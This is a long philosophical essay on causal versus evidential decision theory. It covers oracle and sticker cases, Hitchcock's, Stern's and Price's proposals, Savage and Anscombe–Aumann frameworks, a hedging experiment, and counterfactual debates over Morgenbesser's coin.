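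Oddly, half of the final probability of 1 comes from "toy, mark hers", a world that the news has already ruled out, while "coal, mark hers", which you still take seriously, contributes nothing. When you suppose that you mark your own gift, the probability of "toy, mark hers" moves to "toy, mark yours", which is compatible with the news. The probability of "coal, mark hers" moves to "coal, mark yours", which you then discard because the news excludes it.

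A natural argument for Hitchcock's answer starts from the case where you have the toy and mark your own gift. If you had marked your sister's instead, the oracle would still have told you that the marked gift holds the toy, and since she speaks truly, the toy would have been your sister's. Gallow replies that this argument keeps the oracle's words fixed because they belong to the causal past of your choice, which we normally keep fixed. But here that past may include the choice itself, since your choice affects what the oracle sees and what she says may affect your choice. He thinks we should suppose instead that you choose independently of that past, and then follow the effects forward. On that supposition, if you had marked your sister's gift, the coal would have stayed where it was and the oracle would have reported something different.

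If 400 households are in this position, 100 for each combination, the oracle tells 200 of them that the marked gift holds the toy and the other 200 that it holds the coal. Everyone who hears the first report and marks her own gift gets the toy, but only half of all the people who mark their own gifts get it. The sticker looks effective because the oracle gives the first report only in households where the marked gift happens to hold the toy.

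### The foretold coin again

The following calculation applies Hitchcock's rule to Foreknown Loss, which Gallow's paper does not do. Suppose again that your act credence is 0.4 and your inclination to bet is no evidence about the coin. Before the tip, HB and TB have probability 0.2 each, and HN and TN have 0.3 each. If you suppose that you bet, and leave the coin as it lands, HB and TB get 0.5 each. The tip then rules out HB, which leaves all the probability on TB, so the bet is worth −$50 and you should refuse it.

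Causal Independence already gave this answer under the usual rule. Hitchcock's rule gives it with the other imaging functions too, because each assigns 0.5 to HB and 0.5 to TB before the tip arrives.

| Imaging function | Learn the tip, then suppose the bet | Suppose the bet, then learn the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | $25 | −$50 |
| Sobel's two-part rule | $25 − $75c | −$50 |
| Causal Independence | −$50 | −$50 |

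So someone who wants to keep using the chances at the moment of choice can refuse the bet after all, and her credence c in the act no longer matters.

This works only if she treats the coin's landing tails as part of her evidence. Suppose the oracle is sometimes wrong, so her evidence is only that it *said* "tails". When she chooses, the oracle's words are in the past and the coin still has an even chance of landing heads. If she images on ordinary chances, each world keeps its report but the coin's outcome is drawn again. Heads is then equally probable after either report, so conditioning on the report leaves the bet at $25. Hitchcock's causal models avoid this because the bet does not influence the coin, so the outcome is not redrawn. His rule still needs a judgement about what the bet influences.

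### Is this managing the news?

Lewis accused evidential theorists of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Gallow thinks that the charge also applies to Hitchcock's advice in Sticker. Suppose that your sister has the sticker, that she values the toy at $100, and that she has to pay $90 to mark her own gift. Under Hitchcock's rule, she should pay. But you have looked inside both gifts, and you know that whether hers holds the toy or the coal, she would get the same thing without paying, so marking it would only lose her $90.

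Hitchcock could object that you are an odd adviser. You know what is in the gifts and have heard the oracle, so you already know which one your sister will mark. If the toy is hers and she takes your advice to keep her money, the oracle was wrong. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to No Difference, where anyone who sees $100 in both boxes knows that her friend will take Lefty. Hitchcock agrees with the causal theorists about No Difference, so he cannot dismiss their adviser there.

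His better reply starts from the idea that a choice is an intervention. This idea goes back to *Conditioning and Intervening*, in which Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists is over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. The predictor in No Difference based his prediction on something that normally leads you to choose one way or the other. If you intervene, your choice no longer comes from that source, so it is not evidence about what he predicted. But the oracle in Sticker has seen where the sticker goes. Her report covers your placement however freely you make it, so if you ignore the connection, you are ignoring evidence that your freedom does not undermine.

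This explains why Hitchcock treats the two cases differently. Whether it justifies the different treatment depends on why you should be indifferent in No Difference. Gallow's reason is that neither box would get you more than the other, even if your choice were perfectly predictable. The same reason applies to the sticker. Gallow concludes that Glymour and Meek misdescribe the dispute, since causal and evidential theorists would still disagree about Sticker if they agreed that every choice is an intervention.

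Hitchcock's distinction also has an awkward result for bets. Take the earlier variant in which you learn that you will bet if and only if the coin lands tails. In Foreknown Loss, supposing the bet before taking in this news leaves only TB, so the bet is worth −$50 under Hitchcock's rule. In Early Toss, your informant has seen the coin and predicts your choice from your character. Your bet influences neither the coin nor your character, so the order makes no difference and the bet is still worth about $40. You have the same credences in both cases and no influence on the coin in either, yet Hitchcock tells you to refuse the first bet and accept the second because of how your informant found out.

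Hitchcock's rule still differs from evidential decision theory where a free choice would break the connection. With the friendly bookmaker, for example, the bet is worth $25 under Hitchcock's rule and −$12.50 under evidential decision theory. In Sticker the two theories agree, and Hitchcock has to defend paying the $90 as an evidential theorist would, by pointing out that everyone who hears this news and marks her own gift gets the toy.

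### Setting the news by hand

Reuben Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, also treats options as interventions, but he wants causal verdicts even when the agent has evidence about the outcome of her choice. He explains the difficulty with the rule that two variables in a causal model are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or you have learned the value of something they both cause. Stern illustrates the last possibility with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and then gets food poisoning. If she learns that the lunch was safe, she should become more suspicious of the dinner, although neither supplier affects the other.

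If your choice is an intervention, nothing else in the model causes it. But it can still share effects with things you do not control, and you may know about one of those effects in advance. In Sticker, the match between sticker and toy has the same role as Fiona's illness.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) describes a more realistic case. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition, which is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she smoke, so that the low weight is more likely to come from the smoking? A causal theorist will say no, because smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

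Suppose one baby in ten has the condition, and a baby is underweight if and only if it has the condition or its mother smokes. On Hitchcock's rule, the probability of the condition is 0.1 if she smokes and 1 if she does not, so she should smoke. On the usual rule, if her act credence for smoking is 1/2, the news raises her credence in the condition to 2/11, or about 0.18. Supposing either act leaves it there, so she should not smoke.

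Stern gets the causal verdict another way. He divides the agent's evidence into ordinary evidence E and foreknowledge F, conditions on E alone, and then supposes both the act and an intervention that makes F true. In Gallow's version,

S(A) = Σ_v C₀(v | E) Σ_w would_AF(v)(w) V(w),

where would_AF images on the act and the foreknown fact together. If something outside the model makes the baby underweight, her low weight says nothing about smoking or genes. The probability of the condition is then 0.1 whatever the mother does, and she should not smoke. It seems wrong, all the same, that the news of a low birth weight should leave the probability of the condition where it was. The error is harmless here, but it could matter if she were also deciding whether to pay for a treatment.

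In Foreknown Loss, Stern's rule sets the coin to tails and values the bet at −$50. The rule is harder to apply to Sticker, because nobody can set the match between sticker and toy without changing the sticker or the gifts. If we set the oracle's words by hand instead, they carry no information about the gifts, and each act is worth 1/2, as under the usual rule.

Gallow's main objection concerns facts that you know in advance but that depend on your act. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. On one natural reading of Stern's rule, you first suppose an intervention that makes you $100 richer and then suppose that you take the $1. The second supposition does not undo the first, so you still end up $100 richer. The two acts therefore have equal value, so the rule permits you to take the $1.

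Stern replies that Gallow has applied the rule to cases it doesn't cover. On his view, a choice is genuine only if it is evidentially independent of everything the agent takes as settled. The pregnant woman should therefore consider only the possibility that her baby will be underweight for reasons other than her choice. If she were certain that her choice was the reason, she would have no genuine choice, and the standards of practical rationality would not apply to her. Stern concludes that in Gallow's cases it doesn't matter what you do. This is hardly an improvement, because someone choosing between $1 and $100 can still take either and has an obvious reason to take the $100.

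He supports this account of choice with a principle he calls Chance Indifference, on which a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance. With two options, each must have a chance of 1/2. The news about the baby's weight would push the chance of smoking above 1/2, so it is incompatible with a genuine choice unless the low weight has some other source. (Stern lets chances depend on the agent's evidence, so for him a fair coin that an oracle has reliably foretold to land heads has a chance of 1 of doing so.)

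The principle also helps when there is no foreknowledge. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally. The first gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, the second gives them 0.4 each, and both treat the two events as independent. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to 2/3, because the rain is evidence for the first forecaster. In the same way, a choice could mislead you about things it does not influence, unless every hypothesis about the chances gave your options the same chances.

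Stern thinks that with these restrictions we can keep the evidential theorist's formula and still get causal advice. The remaining disagreement with ordinary evidential theorists is about what counts as a choice. Stern grants that Chance Indifference may well be false, and says that interventionists would then have an argument against causal advice.

### Letting causes depend on evidence

All these arguments assume that the sticker does not influence what Santa gave you. Roberts denies this. He thinks that marking your own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that marking the gift causes Santa to have given you the toy. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, gives a general argument for conclusions of this kind.

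Price sees a tension in Lewis's views. Lewis allows news from a crystal ball to override what an agent knows about chance, but in Newcomb's problem he does not allow evidence to override what she knows about causes. Price says that Hall suggested, roughly, counting all evidence about chance as admissible, so that news from a crystal ball shows that the chances are strange and credence never has to depart from them. Price proposes the same for causation. If an act is still good evidence for an outcome given everything the agent knows, she should conclude that the causal relations are unusual. Causal and evidential decision theory would then be related as chance and credence are.

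In Sticker, this changes the imaging function but not the order of operations. If marking your gift would bring it about that Santa gave you the toy, all the probability goes to "toy, mark yours", and the act is worth 1 under the usual rule. In Foreknown Loss, your bet is no evidence about the coin once you have the tip, so Price has no reason to say that the bet influences the coin, and it is worth −$50.

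The tension in Lewis is less serious than Price suggests. A causal theorist can let the oracle's tip determine her credence in tails and still deny that she should act for the sake of things her act is only evidence for. A follower of Causal Independence does this in Foreknown Loss, and refuses the bet without becoming an evidential theorist.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, make the point with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. For months, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem, and ask the causal theorist how she knows that the word does not keep bills away.

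She could rely on an independent test of causation, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. But then she has to explain why rational action should always respect that test, even when a reliable way of avoiding bills fails it. Or she could define a cause as whatever it is rational to use as a means. Then she needs to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say what it causes, so she can't use her theory to decide whether to say it.

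Price can also answer Gallow directly. The charge of managing the news holds only if your sister has no control over the gifts, which Price disputes. He could add that you see no point in her paying the $90 only because you have looked, so the sticker no longer gives you any evidence about the toy. But then whether the sticker influences the gifts seems to depend on who is asking, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a decision rule.

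The envelopes are also a better case for Price than the sticker is. A correlation that holds for months and has no other explanation normally persuades people of a causal connection, so a causal theorist could accept that saying "Click!" prevents bills. In Sticker we already have another explanation, since the oracle saw the result and her report selects the households where the toy and the sticker coincide. A theorist who accepts backward causation for the envelopes therefore need not accept it for the gifts.

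Price sides with evidential decision theory in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where he would take one box. In more realistic versions he sides with the causal theorists, but he thinks evidential theorists should too. Price and Liu leave open whether to use the word "cause" so that the two theories always agree, or so that they sometimes conflict and the evidential theory takes precedence. Either way, an agent who follows Price and Liu will never act against evidential decision theory as they understand it.

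## When the proposals give the same advice

Most of the disagreements so far depend on the oracle. Suppose she never arrives in Foreknown Loss, so you have no news about the toss. If your act credence is again 0.4 and your inclination to bet is no evidence about the coin, you have credence 0.2 in each of HB and TB and 0.3 in each of HN and TN. Each entry in the first three rows of the table is Gallow's value for betting at a world multiplied by your credence in that world. The last row uses your credences conditional on betting, which are 0.5 in each of HB and TB.

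| Rule | HB | HN | TB | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance at the moment of choice | $5 | $7.50 | $5 | $7.50 | $25 |
| Sobel's two-part rule (strong centring) | $20 | $7.50 | −$10 | $7.50 | $25 |
| Causal Independence | $20 | $30 | −$10 | −$15 | $25 |
| Conditioning on the bet | $50 | none | −$25 | none | $25 |

The rules assign the bet different values at particular worlds, but the totals are the same and would remain so with a different act credence. Hitchcock's rule also gives $25, because there is no new information to update on after supposing the bet. The view that every act has a definite outcome gives $25 too, however the outcomes of betting and declining are paired.

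### Why the totals match

This agreement depends on three facts about you: your credences follow the chances, so your credence in heads equals your expectation of its chance; you have no inadmissible evidence; and your bet is not evidence about the coin.

Gallow proves part of the general result in an appendix. He starts from a set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, such that each hypothesis K together with an act A determines the chances. Call these chances ch_AK. The set is admissible if, for every proposition X,

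C(X | AK) = ch_AK(X).

This equation holds if your credences follow the chances and you have no inadmissible evidence. We also assume that supposing A redistributes the probability of every world where K is true according to ch_AK. The proof then has three steps.

- Your credence in AK given AK is 1, so ch_AK also gives AK probability 1. Supposing A therefore moves no probability from one hypothesis to another, and each K keeps the credence C(K).
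- All the K-worlds distribute their probability in the same way, so each world w receives the share ch_AK(w) of K's probability. By admissibility, this share is C(w | AK).
- The expected value of A is therefore Σ_K C(K) Σ_w C(w | AK) V(w), which is Lewis's formula.

The oracle's tip breaks the second step, because your credence in heads given the bet then no longer matches the chance.

Gallow also shows that more detailed hypotheses give the same result, as long as they are admissible. If k is a more detailed version of K, then for each world, A has the same chance of leading to it given k as given K, so A's value is the same. Lewis and Skyrms can therefore disagree about how much a hypothesis should hold fixed and still give the same advice about every bet.

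The theorem does not cover hypotheses that specify how the coin will land. Given such a hypothesis, your credence in heads is 1 or 0, but the chance of heads when you choose is 1/2, so the hypothesis is not admissible. We therefore need another argument for strong centring and Causal Independence. Rabinowicz remarked in his letter to Lewis that in "normal" cases an agent's expectation of the centred chance should equal her expectation of the ordinary chance. He did not prove this, but there is a short proof.

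The two-part rule differs from the ordinary-chance rule only at worlds where you bet, where it gives heads a weight of 1 or 0. The average of these weights over those worlds is C(H | B), your credence in heads given that you bet. If your credences follow the chances, this equals the average chance of heads over the same worlds, so the two rules give the same total.

Causal Independence uses the coin's actual landing at every world, so it gives heads a total weight of C(H). The ordinary-chance rule gives heads a weight equal to your expectation of its chance. These are also equal if your credences follow the chances. (We have to take the chances late enough that the chance of heads is the same whether or not you bet, which was not so before the flash of light in the earlier example.)

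Neither argument assumes that your bet is no evidence about the coin. Only conditioning needs that assumption, because it weights heads by C(H | B), which can differ from C(H).

### Dropping the conditions

In every row of the next table, your act credence is 0.4 and you expect the chance of heads to be 1/2.

| Your situation | Ordinary chance | Two-part rule | Causal Independence | Conditioning |
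|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| A hunch that the coin will land tails | $25 | $13 | −$5 | −$5 |
| The oracle foretells tails | $25 | −$5 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Your bet is evidence about the coin's bias | $25 | $25 | $25 | $2.50 |
| The oracle foretells that you will bet if and only if the coin lands tails | $25 | −$5 | $40 | −$50 |

In the second row, you are sure that the coin is fair, but your credence in heads is 0.3 for no good reason. Your credences no longer follow the chances, although you have no evidence that Lewis would call inadmissible. The hunch makes the rules diverge just as the oracle's tip does, but by less, because the arithmetic depends only on the gap between credence and chance. On Causal Independence, you should decline whenever your credence in heads is below 1/3. So the choice between the rules can matter even without an oracle, provided that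 decision theory applies to people with hunches.

The fourth row needs a different coin. Suppose its chance of landing heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and you think these equally likely. The bookmaker knows which it is, and she is friendlier when the coin favours tails. As a result, you bet with probability 0.2 if it favours heads and 0.6 if it favours tails. The bet is worth $70 in the first case and −$20 in the second, which averages $25, and all three causal rules give that value. But your credence in heads given that you bet is

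(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.35,

so conditioning makes the bet worth only $2.50. If the bet cost $5 more, an evidential theorist would decline it and the causal theorists would all still accept.

In the last row, all four rules disagree. The oracle's news is inadmissible. It also makes your bet evidence about a coin that the bet does not influence, just as Fiona's food poisoning made her lunch evidence about her dinner.

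### Savage's states

Standard decision theory avoids most of these questions by the way it describes a choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If the states are heads and tails, betting assigns a gain of $100 to heads and a loss of $50 to tails, while declining assigns $0 to both. The expected utility of an act f is

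U(f) = Σ_s P(s) u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u measures how much she values an outcome. The probabilities are the same for every act, and nothing in the formula refers to when the coin is tossed.

Using the same probabilities for every act makes sense only if the act does not affect which state is actual. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Michael Titelbaum, presents Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory as an improvement on Savage's because it also applies when states depend probabilistically on acts. Jeffrey's theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, so it gives the $2.50 in the last column of the table for the biased coin, where Savage's formula gives $25.

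With heads and tails as the states, Savage's formula agrees with Causal Independence in every row of the table, since both weight heads by your credence in heads. But this doesn't show that Savage would have sided with Gallow, because Savage's theory leaves the choice of states to whoever applies it. Someone who uses ordinary chances can say that when you bet on a late toss, the only relevant fact already settled is that the coin is fair. There is then only one state, in which the bet gives you an even chance of winning. Savage's theory doesn't allow an act to have a chance as its outcome, so describing the bet this way requires a theory that does.

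### The horse race and the roulette wheel

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann provided one in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). They distinguished horse races, whose probabilities the agent must judge for herself, from roulette wheels, whose probabilities everyone knows. An act assigns a lottery on the wheel to each possible result of the race. The race comes first, and the wheel then determines the prize. They also assumed that if a prize depends on both, it makes no difference to the agent whether the wheel is spun before or after the race. Economists call this the reversal-of-order assumption.

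A simple example comes from an experiment in *Hedging and Ambiguity* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2016). A bag holds 24 marbles, each blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a marble and toss a fair coin. You win €5 if the marble is blue and the coin lands heads, or if the marble is yellow and the coin lands tails.

- If the draw comes first, a blue marble leaves you with a bet on heads, and a yellow marble leaves you with a bet on tails.
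- If the toss comes first, heads leaves you with a bet on blue, and tails leaves you with a bet on yellow.

Let p be your probability for blue. In the first order, your probability of winning is p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2, and in the second it is 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p). Both equal 1/2 whatever p is, so the order makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility.

The order of the toss and the draw can matter to someone who dislikes unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. Suppose she thinks the bag could hold anything from 6 to 18 blue marbles, and she values a bet by its worst case. If the draw comes first, she will have an even chance of €5 whichever colour comes out, which is worth €2.50. If the toss comes first, heads leaves her with a bet on blue, which is worth €1.25 because in the worst case only 6 of the 24 marbles are blue. Tails leaves her with a bet on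 yellow, which is also worth €1.25 because in the worst case only 6 are yellow. The same prizes are therefore worth half as much to her when the toss comes first.

This calculation treats the two stages separately, and its two worst cases cannot both be true of one bag. If she considered the whole bet in advance, she would see that she has an even chance of winning however many marbles are blue. An ambiguity-averse person therefore violates the assumption only if she values bets stage by stage. *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024) makes a related point about Anscombe and Aumann's framework. Putting the horse race first is harmless if people maximise expected utility, but it rules out some plausible choices by people who dislike ambiguity.

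Reversal of order concerns two uncertain events, not an act and an event, so it does not imply that late and early tosses should be treated alike. The framework also does not settle the dispute about Foreknown Loss. It weights the results of the wheel by their known chances and the results of the race by the agent's own probabilities. Even after the oracle's tip, the bet is worth $25 if we treat the coin as a wheel, but it is worth −$50 if we treat the coin as a race. Without inadmissible evidence, either description gives $25.

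### Does the order matter to people?

Oechssler and colleagues tested whether people would use the coin to hedge against the unknown mix of marbles. Each subject chose a colour to bet on if the coin landed heads and a colour to bet on if it landed tails. Choosing different colours was a hedge because it gave an even chance of winning regardless of the mix. A correct bet paid €5, on top of €3 for taking part. Each subject made only this one combined decision, so nobody could hedge across several questions.

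There were three groups, which differed only in the timing:

- 60 subjects decided, then saw the draw, then saw the toss;
- 58 decided, then saw the toss, then saw the draw;
- 60 decided after someone had tossed the coin under a cup, then saw how it had landed, then saw the draw.

The researchers expected less hedging in the second group than in the first, because they thought the unknown mix would seem to matter again once the coin had landed. They expected still less in the third. About a third of the subjects hedged, and the difference between the first two groups was far from significant (p = 0.80). Slightly fewer people hedged when the coin was already under the cup, but that difference wasn't significant either. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets 2019), concludes that the assumption "seems to hold".

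The verdict is rightly cautious, because with about 60 people in each group, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The low rate of hedging is also a problem. People who chose colours at random would have hedged half the time, so most of these subjects either did not see the opportunity or did not want it. Blue came first on the decision sheet, and many more people chose blue twice than yellow twice, which suggests that a good number were indifferent. The order of events could hardly matter to someone who does not care about the unknown mix.

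The second and third groups differ only in whether the coin was tossed after the decision or before it, so they also closely resemble the pair of bets in Foreknown Loss and Early Toss. But in these groups nobody had looked under the cup, and no oracle had reported on the later toss. If a subject's credences followed the chances, all the proposals value the late and early tosses alike, so the result doesn't support one proposal over another.

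## Would an independent coin have landed the same way?

Gallow's Causal Independence is the assumption that events your act does not influence would have turned out the same if you had acted differently. Much of its appeal comes from an example by Sidney Morgenbesser, which Michael Slote reported in a footnote in 1978. Someone tosses an indeterministic coin, meaning that the laws of nature and everything before the toss leave open how it will land. While it is in the air, you decline a bet on heads. It lands heads. It seems obvious that you would have won if you had bet.

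Yet your chance of winning was only 1/2 when you declined. If you would still have won had you bet, we must hold fixed how the coin landed when we suppose that you bet, even though it landed after your choice. By the same reasoning, the bet in Foreknown Loss is worth −$50 at TN, where you decline and the coin lands tails. Slote thought the sentence about Morgenbesser's coin might be false. If it is, Gallow needs another argument for the −$50 value.

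### Regret and relief

People often rely on such sentences. *Counterfactuals and the benefit of hindsight* (Edgington 2006) describes a man who narrowly misses a plane, which then crashes because of chance events that his being on board would not have affected. He is relieved because he would probably be dead if he had caught it, though nobody could have known this when he reached the gate.

Edgington also describes watching a rival win an indeterministic lottery. If Slote is right, you could truly say that your rival would very probably have lost if you had scratched your nose a minute earlier. It would then be a pity that you did not scratch it, which is absurd.

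Edgington's own theory does not easily explain these judgements. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) holds that a counterfactual is neither true nor false. It expresses how likely you think one thing was, usually at some earlier time, on the supposition of another. This is close to Skyrms's Thesis, and on its own would make you only 50% confident that you would have won the bet. Edgington therefore allows later events to overrule the earlier chance. If a doomsayer had warned the man that he would die if he boarded, we could say after the crash that the doomsayer was right, even though the warning was groundless.

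*Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips 2007) reports Jonathan Bennett's objection to this move. Before the flight, a crash was very unlikely whether or not the man boarded, so no probability at that time made the warning right. We call the warning right only because we already accept the counterfactual that Edgington wanted to explain in terms of earlier probabilities. The objection damages her explanation, but Bennett accepts the judgements.

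### Lewis's ranking of worlds

Lewis's theory has a different difficulty. On his account, "if A were done, O would result" is true if some world where A is done and O results is closer to the actual world than any world where A is done and O does not. In 1979 he ranked the criteria for closeness. The most important is avoiding big violations of the actual laws, followed by matching the actual world perfectly over as large a region as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity comes last and has "little or no importance".

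Suppose you bet on tails, the coin lands heads, and you lose. Would you have won if you had bet on heads? To answer, we compare a world where you bet on heads and the coin lands heads with one where you bet on heads and it lands tails. Both need the same small violation of the laws of nature to change your bet, and both match the actual world perfectly until then. Only approximate similarity to the actual world could make one closer than the other. If approximate similarity doesn't count, they are equally close, so it is false that you would have won.

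Suppose instead that it counts for a little. The first world matches the actual landing, but the second matches your actual loss. Schaffer (2004) points out in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* that either the landing or the loss might have the wider consequences. If your losing led to a war, the world where you still lose would resemble the actual world more, and Lewis's theory would imply that you would have lost.

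Giving approximate similarity more weight would produce wrong answers in other cases. In an example from Pavel Tichý, Fred always takes his hat when it rains and takes it half the time when the weather is fine. It is raining, and he has his hat. We would be wrong to say that he would have taken it if the weather had been fine, so we cannot keep every later fact fixed. Lewis saw that the two examples support opposite conclusions about how much approximate similarity should count, and he admitted that he did not know why.

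Schaffer proposes counting only similarity in facts that are causally independent of what we are supposing. How the coin lands then counts, but your losing and Fred's hat do not. He argues that we should expect an outcome to vary if it depends on the supposition, so a difference in that outcome should not make a world more distant.

This solves the puzzle but creates a problem for Lewis, who wanted to explain causation by counterfactuals. On his account, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If we must know what causes what before we can evaluate a counterfactual, the explanation is circular. Edgington recommends giving up Lewis's analysis of causation. Schaffer thinks the circle is harmless, because causal and counterfactual facts can both still depend on the arrangement of events in the world, and because few concepts have strict definitions.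 The circle does not affect a decision theorist who takes causal influence as understood, as Gallow does.

### Causal or probabilistic independence?

Paul Noordhof proposed keeping fixed the facts that are probabilistically independent of the supposition, meaning roughly that their chance would be the same whether or not the supposition held. Schaffer objected that this gets Morgenbesser's coin wrong. You have an even chance of winning whichever side you bet on, so your losing seems independent of your choice of side, and we would have to keep it fixed.

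Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, replies that we should repeat the test each time we keep a fact. How the coin lands is independent of your bet, so we keep that fact. Given how it lands, your chance of winning is 1 if you bet on that side and 0 if you bet on the other, so winning is no longer independent of your choice. He adds that if you had not bet at all, you would have had no chance of winning.

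He then uses the hat example against Schaffer. Suppose Fred takes his hat 90% of the time when it rains and 50% of the time when it is fine. Today it is raining and he takes his hat, but he hasn't noticed the rain, so it did not cause him to take it. Fine weather might not have made him leave it behind, either. As Noordhof understands causal independence, Fred's taking the hat is therefore independent of the weather, and Schaffer must say that Fred would still have taken it if the weather had been fine. That seems wrong, because Fred is less likely to take his hat in fine weather than in rain.

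Schaffer can avoid this result by counting any influence on the chance of an event as causal influence. But equal chances do not always show a lack of influence, since an act might affect an event in two opposite ways that cancel out. The causal diagrams that Gallow uses handle both examples, because they show the separate routes by which one thing affects another. In Foreknown Loss the choice between the two tests makes no difference, since your bet affects neither the coin nor its chance of landing heads.

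### Is the intuition secretly deterministic?

Phillips defends Slote by comparing two poker games. In the first, Doyle folds with the three and five of clubs, and the dealer then turns over the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. Doyle is right to think he would have won if he had stayed in, because the order of the deck was settled before he folded.

In the second game, a random generator produces the same three cards after Doyle folds, by an indeterministic process that his decision does not affect. Phillips thinks that Doyle would be wrong to say he would have won. If he had stayed in, all the factors causally relevant to the cards would have been the same, but those factors fix only the chances. We judge otherwise because we are used to cards and coins whose results depend on hidden facts that were already in place. Phillips accepts that it is likewise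 true, though useless, that your rival in the lottery would probably have lost if you had scratched your nose.

Derek Parfit asked Phillips whether it matters if the future is as real as the present, and Phillips thought it did not. This is relevant to Gallow, who assumes there is already a fact about how tomorrow's coin will land. We cannot infer from that fact alone how the coin would have landed if you had chosen differently.

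Ahmed (2011), in *Out of the Closet*, gives an argument for Doyle's thought that does not mention determinism:

- If an act makes no difference to an event that actually happens, the event would still have happened without the act.
- An act makes no difference to events to which it is causally irrelevant.
- Doyle's folding is causally irrelevant to the cards.

The same cards would therefore have come up if Doyle had stayed in. These premises imply only that the result would have been the same in the closest worlds where he stays in. They do not imply determinism, which says that the causes of the cards could not have produced any other result. Phillips (2011), in *Stuck in the closet*, replies that even if the premises are consistent with indeterminism, they may seem plausible only to people who tacitly assume determinism. He also asks why worlds with different cards should count as less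 close, given that they have the same laws and causes.

Ahmed and Phillips seem to bear about the same burden of proof. Ahmed has no independent reason for his measure of closeness, and Phillips has no direct evidence for his diagnosis. Goodsell, a critic of Morgenbesser, uses an example to show how far the intuition extends, and it also gives some reason to doubt Phillips's diagnosis. A radioactive particle decays near Jupiter while you toss a coin on Earth. It seems clear that the particle would still have decayed if your coin had landed the other way, even to people who know that radioactive decay is random.

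Ahmed also argues that Phillips's view undermines a useful kind of inference. For example, if the grass is dry but would have been wet had it rained, then it did not rain. Suppose that an earthquake occurred although its chance was 1%, and that a volcanic eruption beforehand would not have affected it. Someone who matches her confidence in counterfactuals to earlier chances should be 99% confident that the earthquake would not have occurred if there had been an eruption. Since it did occur, she should apparently be 99% confident that there was no eruption. But by a parallel argument, she should also be 99% confident that there was one.

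Phillips answers that the inference is not always reliable when its premises are uncertain, because counterfactuals are not propositions and we cannot treat their probabilities in the usual way. Only people who share Edgington's general view can give this answer. Followers of Lewis can instead say that if the earthquake might or might not have occurred after an eruption, "it would not have occurred" is false, so the argument has a false premise. Ahmed's argument therefore works best against people who treat counterfactuals as propositions and also match their credences in them to earlier chances.

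### When someone else presses the button

In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein (2021) agrees with Slote and argues that the rule of keeping causally independent facts fixed gives a wrong answer in a related case. A machine tosses a coin by firing a photon, which is equally likely to go through either of two slits, one leading to heads and the other to tails. Susan presses the button and the coin lands heads. If Lucky had pressed the button instead, surely the coin might have landed tails.

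However, the chance of heads is 1/2 no matter who presses the button, or when or how. Loewenstein infers that how the coin lands is causally independent of who presses. Under the rule, we then hold the outcome fixed at heads, which implies that the coin would certainly have landed heads for Lucky too.

Bennett's theory avoids this by keeping a later fact only if it comes about through the same causal chain as it actually did. Lucky's pressing the button would have started a new chain, but a different bet would have left Susan's toss as it was. Loewenstein finds this reply ad hoc. She argues that pressing the button causes the coin to land, but nothing causes it to land heads rather than tails, so it should not matter which chain the toss belongs to. She compares the coin to a bomb that has an even chance of exploding if someone sets it. Setting the bomb makes an explosion possible, but nothing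 determines whether it then goes off.

Her argument shows that Gallow's principle is ambiguous. Suppose a causal diagram has a variable for who presses the button. If the variable's possible values include nobody pressing, it affects the chance of heads, so we draw the landing afresh when we suppose that Lucky presses. If the only values are Susan and Lucky, the chance is the same for both, and the diagram gives no reason to treat the landing as dependent on who presses. The answer should not depend on whether we list a third possibility. Bennett's distinction between one toss and another is a reasonable way to settle the matter, even if it adds something to the idea of influence on chances. This ambiguity does not arise in Foreknown Loss, because the same toss takes place whether or not you bet.

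Morgenbesser's coin also bears on strong centring. *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (2009) argues from the original judgement as follows:

- If you had bet on heads, you would have won, so the coin would have landed heads.
- The toss came before the offer, so you would have been betting on a coin that someone had tossed. If someone had tossed the coin and you had bet, it would therefore have landed heads.
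- Your bet is irrelevant to the toss and to its result, so we can leave it out. If someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads.

In the story, someone tossed the coin and it landed heads, so the last line is the sort of judgement that strong centring requires about a result that depends on what we are supposing. Bennett accepts Morgenbesser's judgement but rejects this one. His position is consistent, since dropping part of a supposition is not always valid, but it is hard to see how leaving out an irrelevant bet could make the difference. Gallow adopts Causal Independence and strong centring as separate principles. If this argument is right, someone who accepts Causal Independence because of Morgenbesser's coin already has a reason to accept strong centring.

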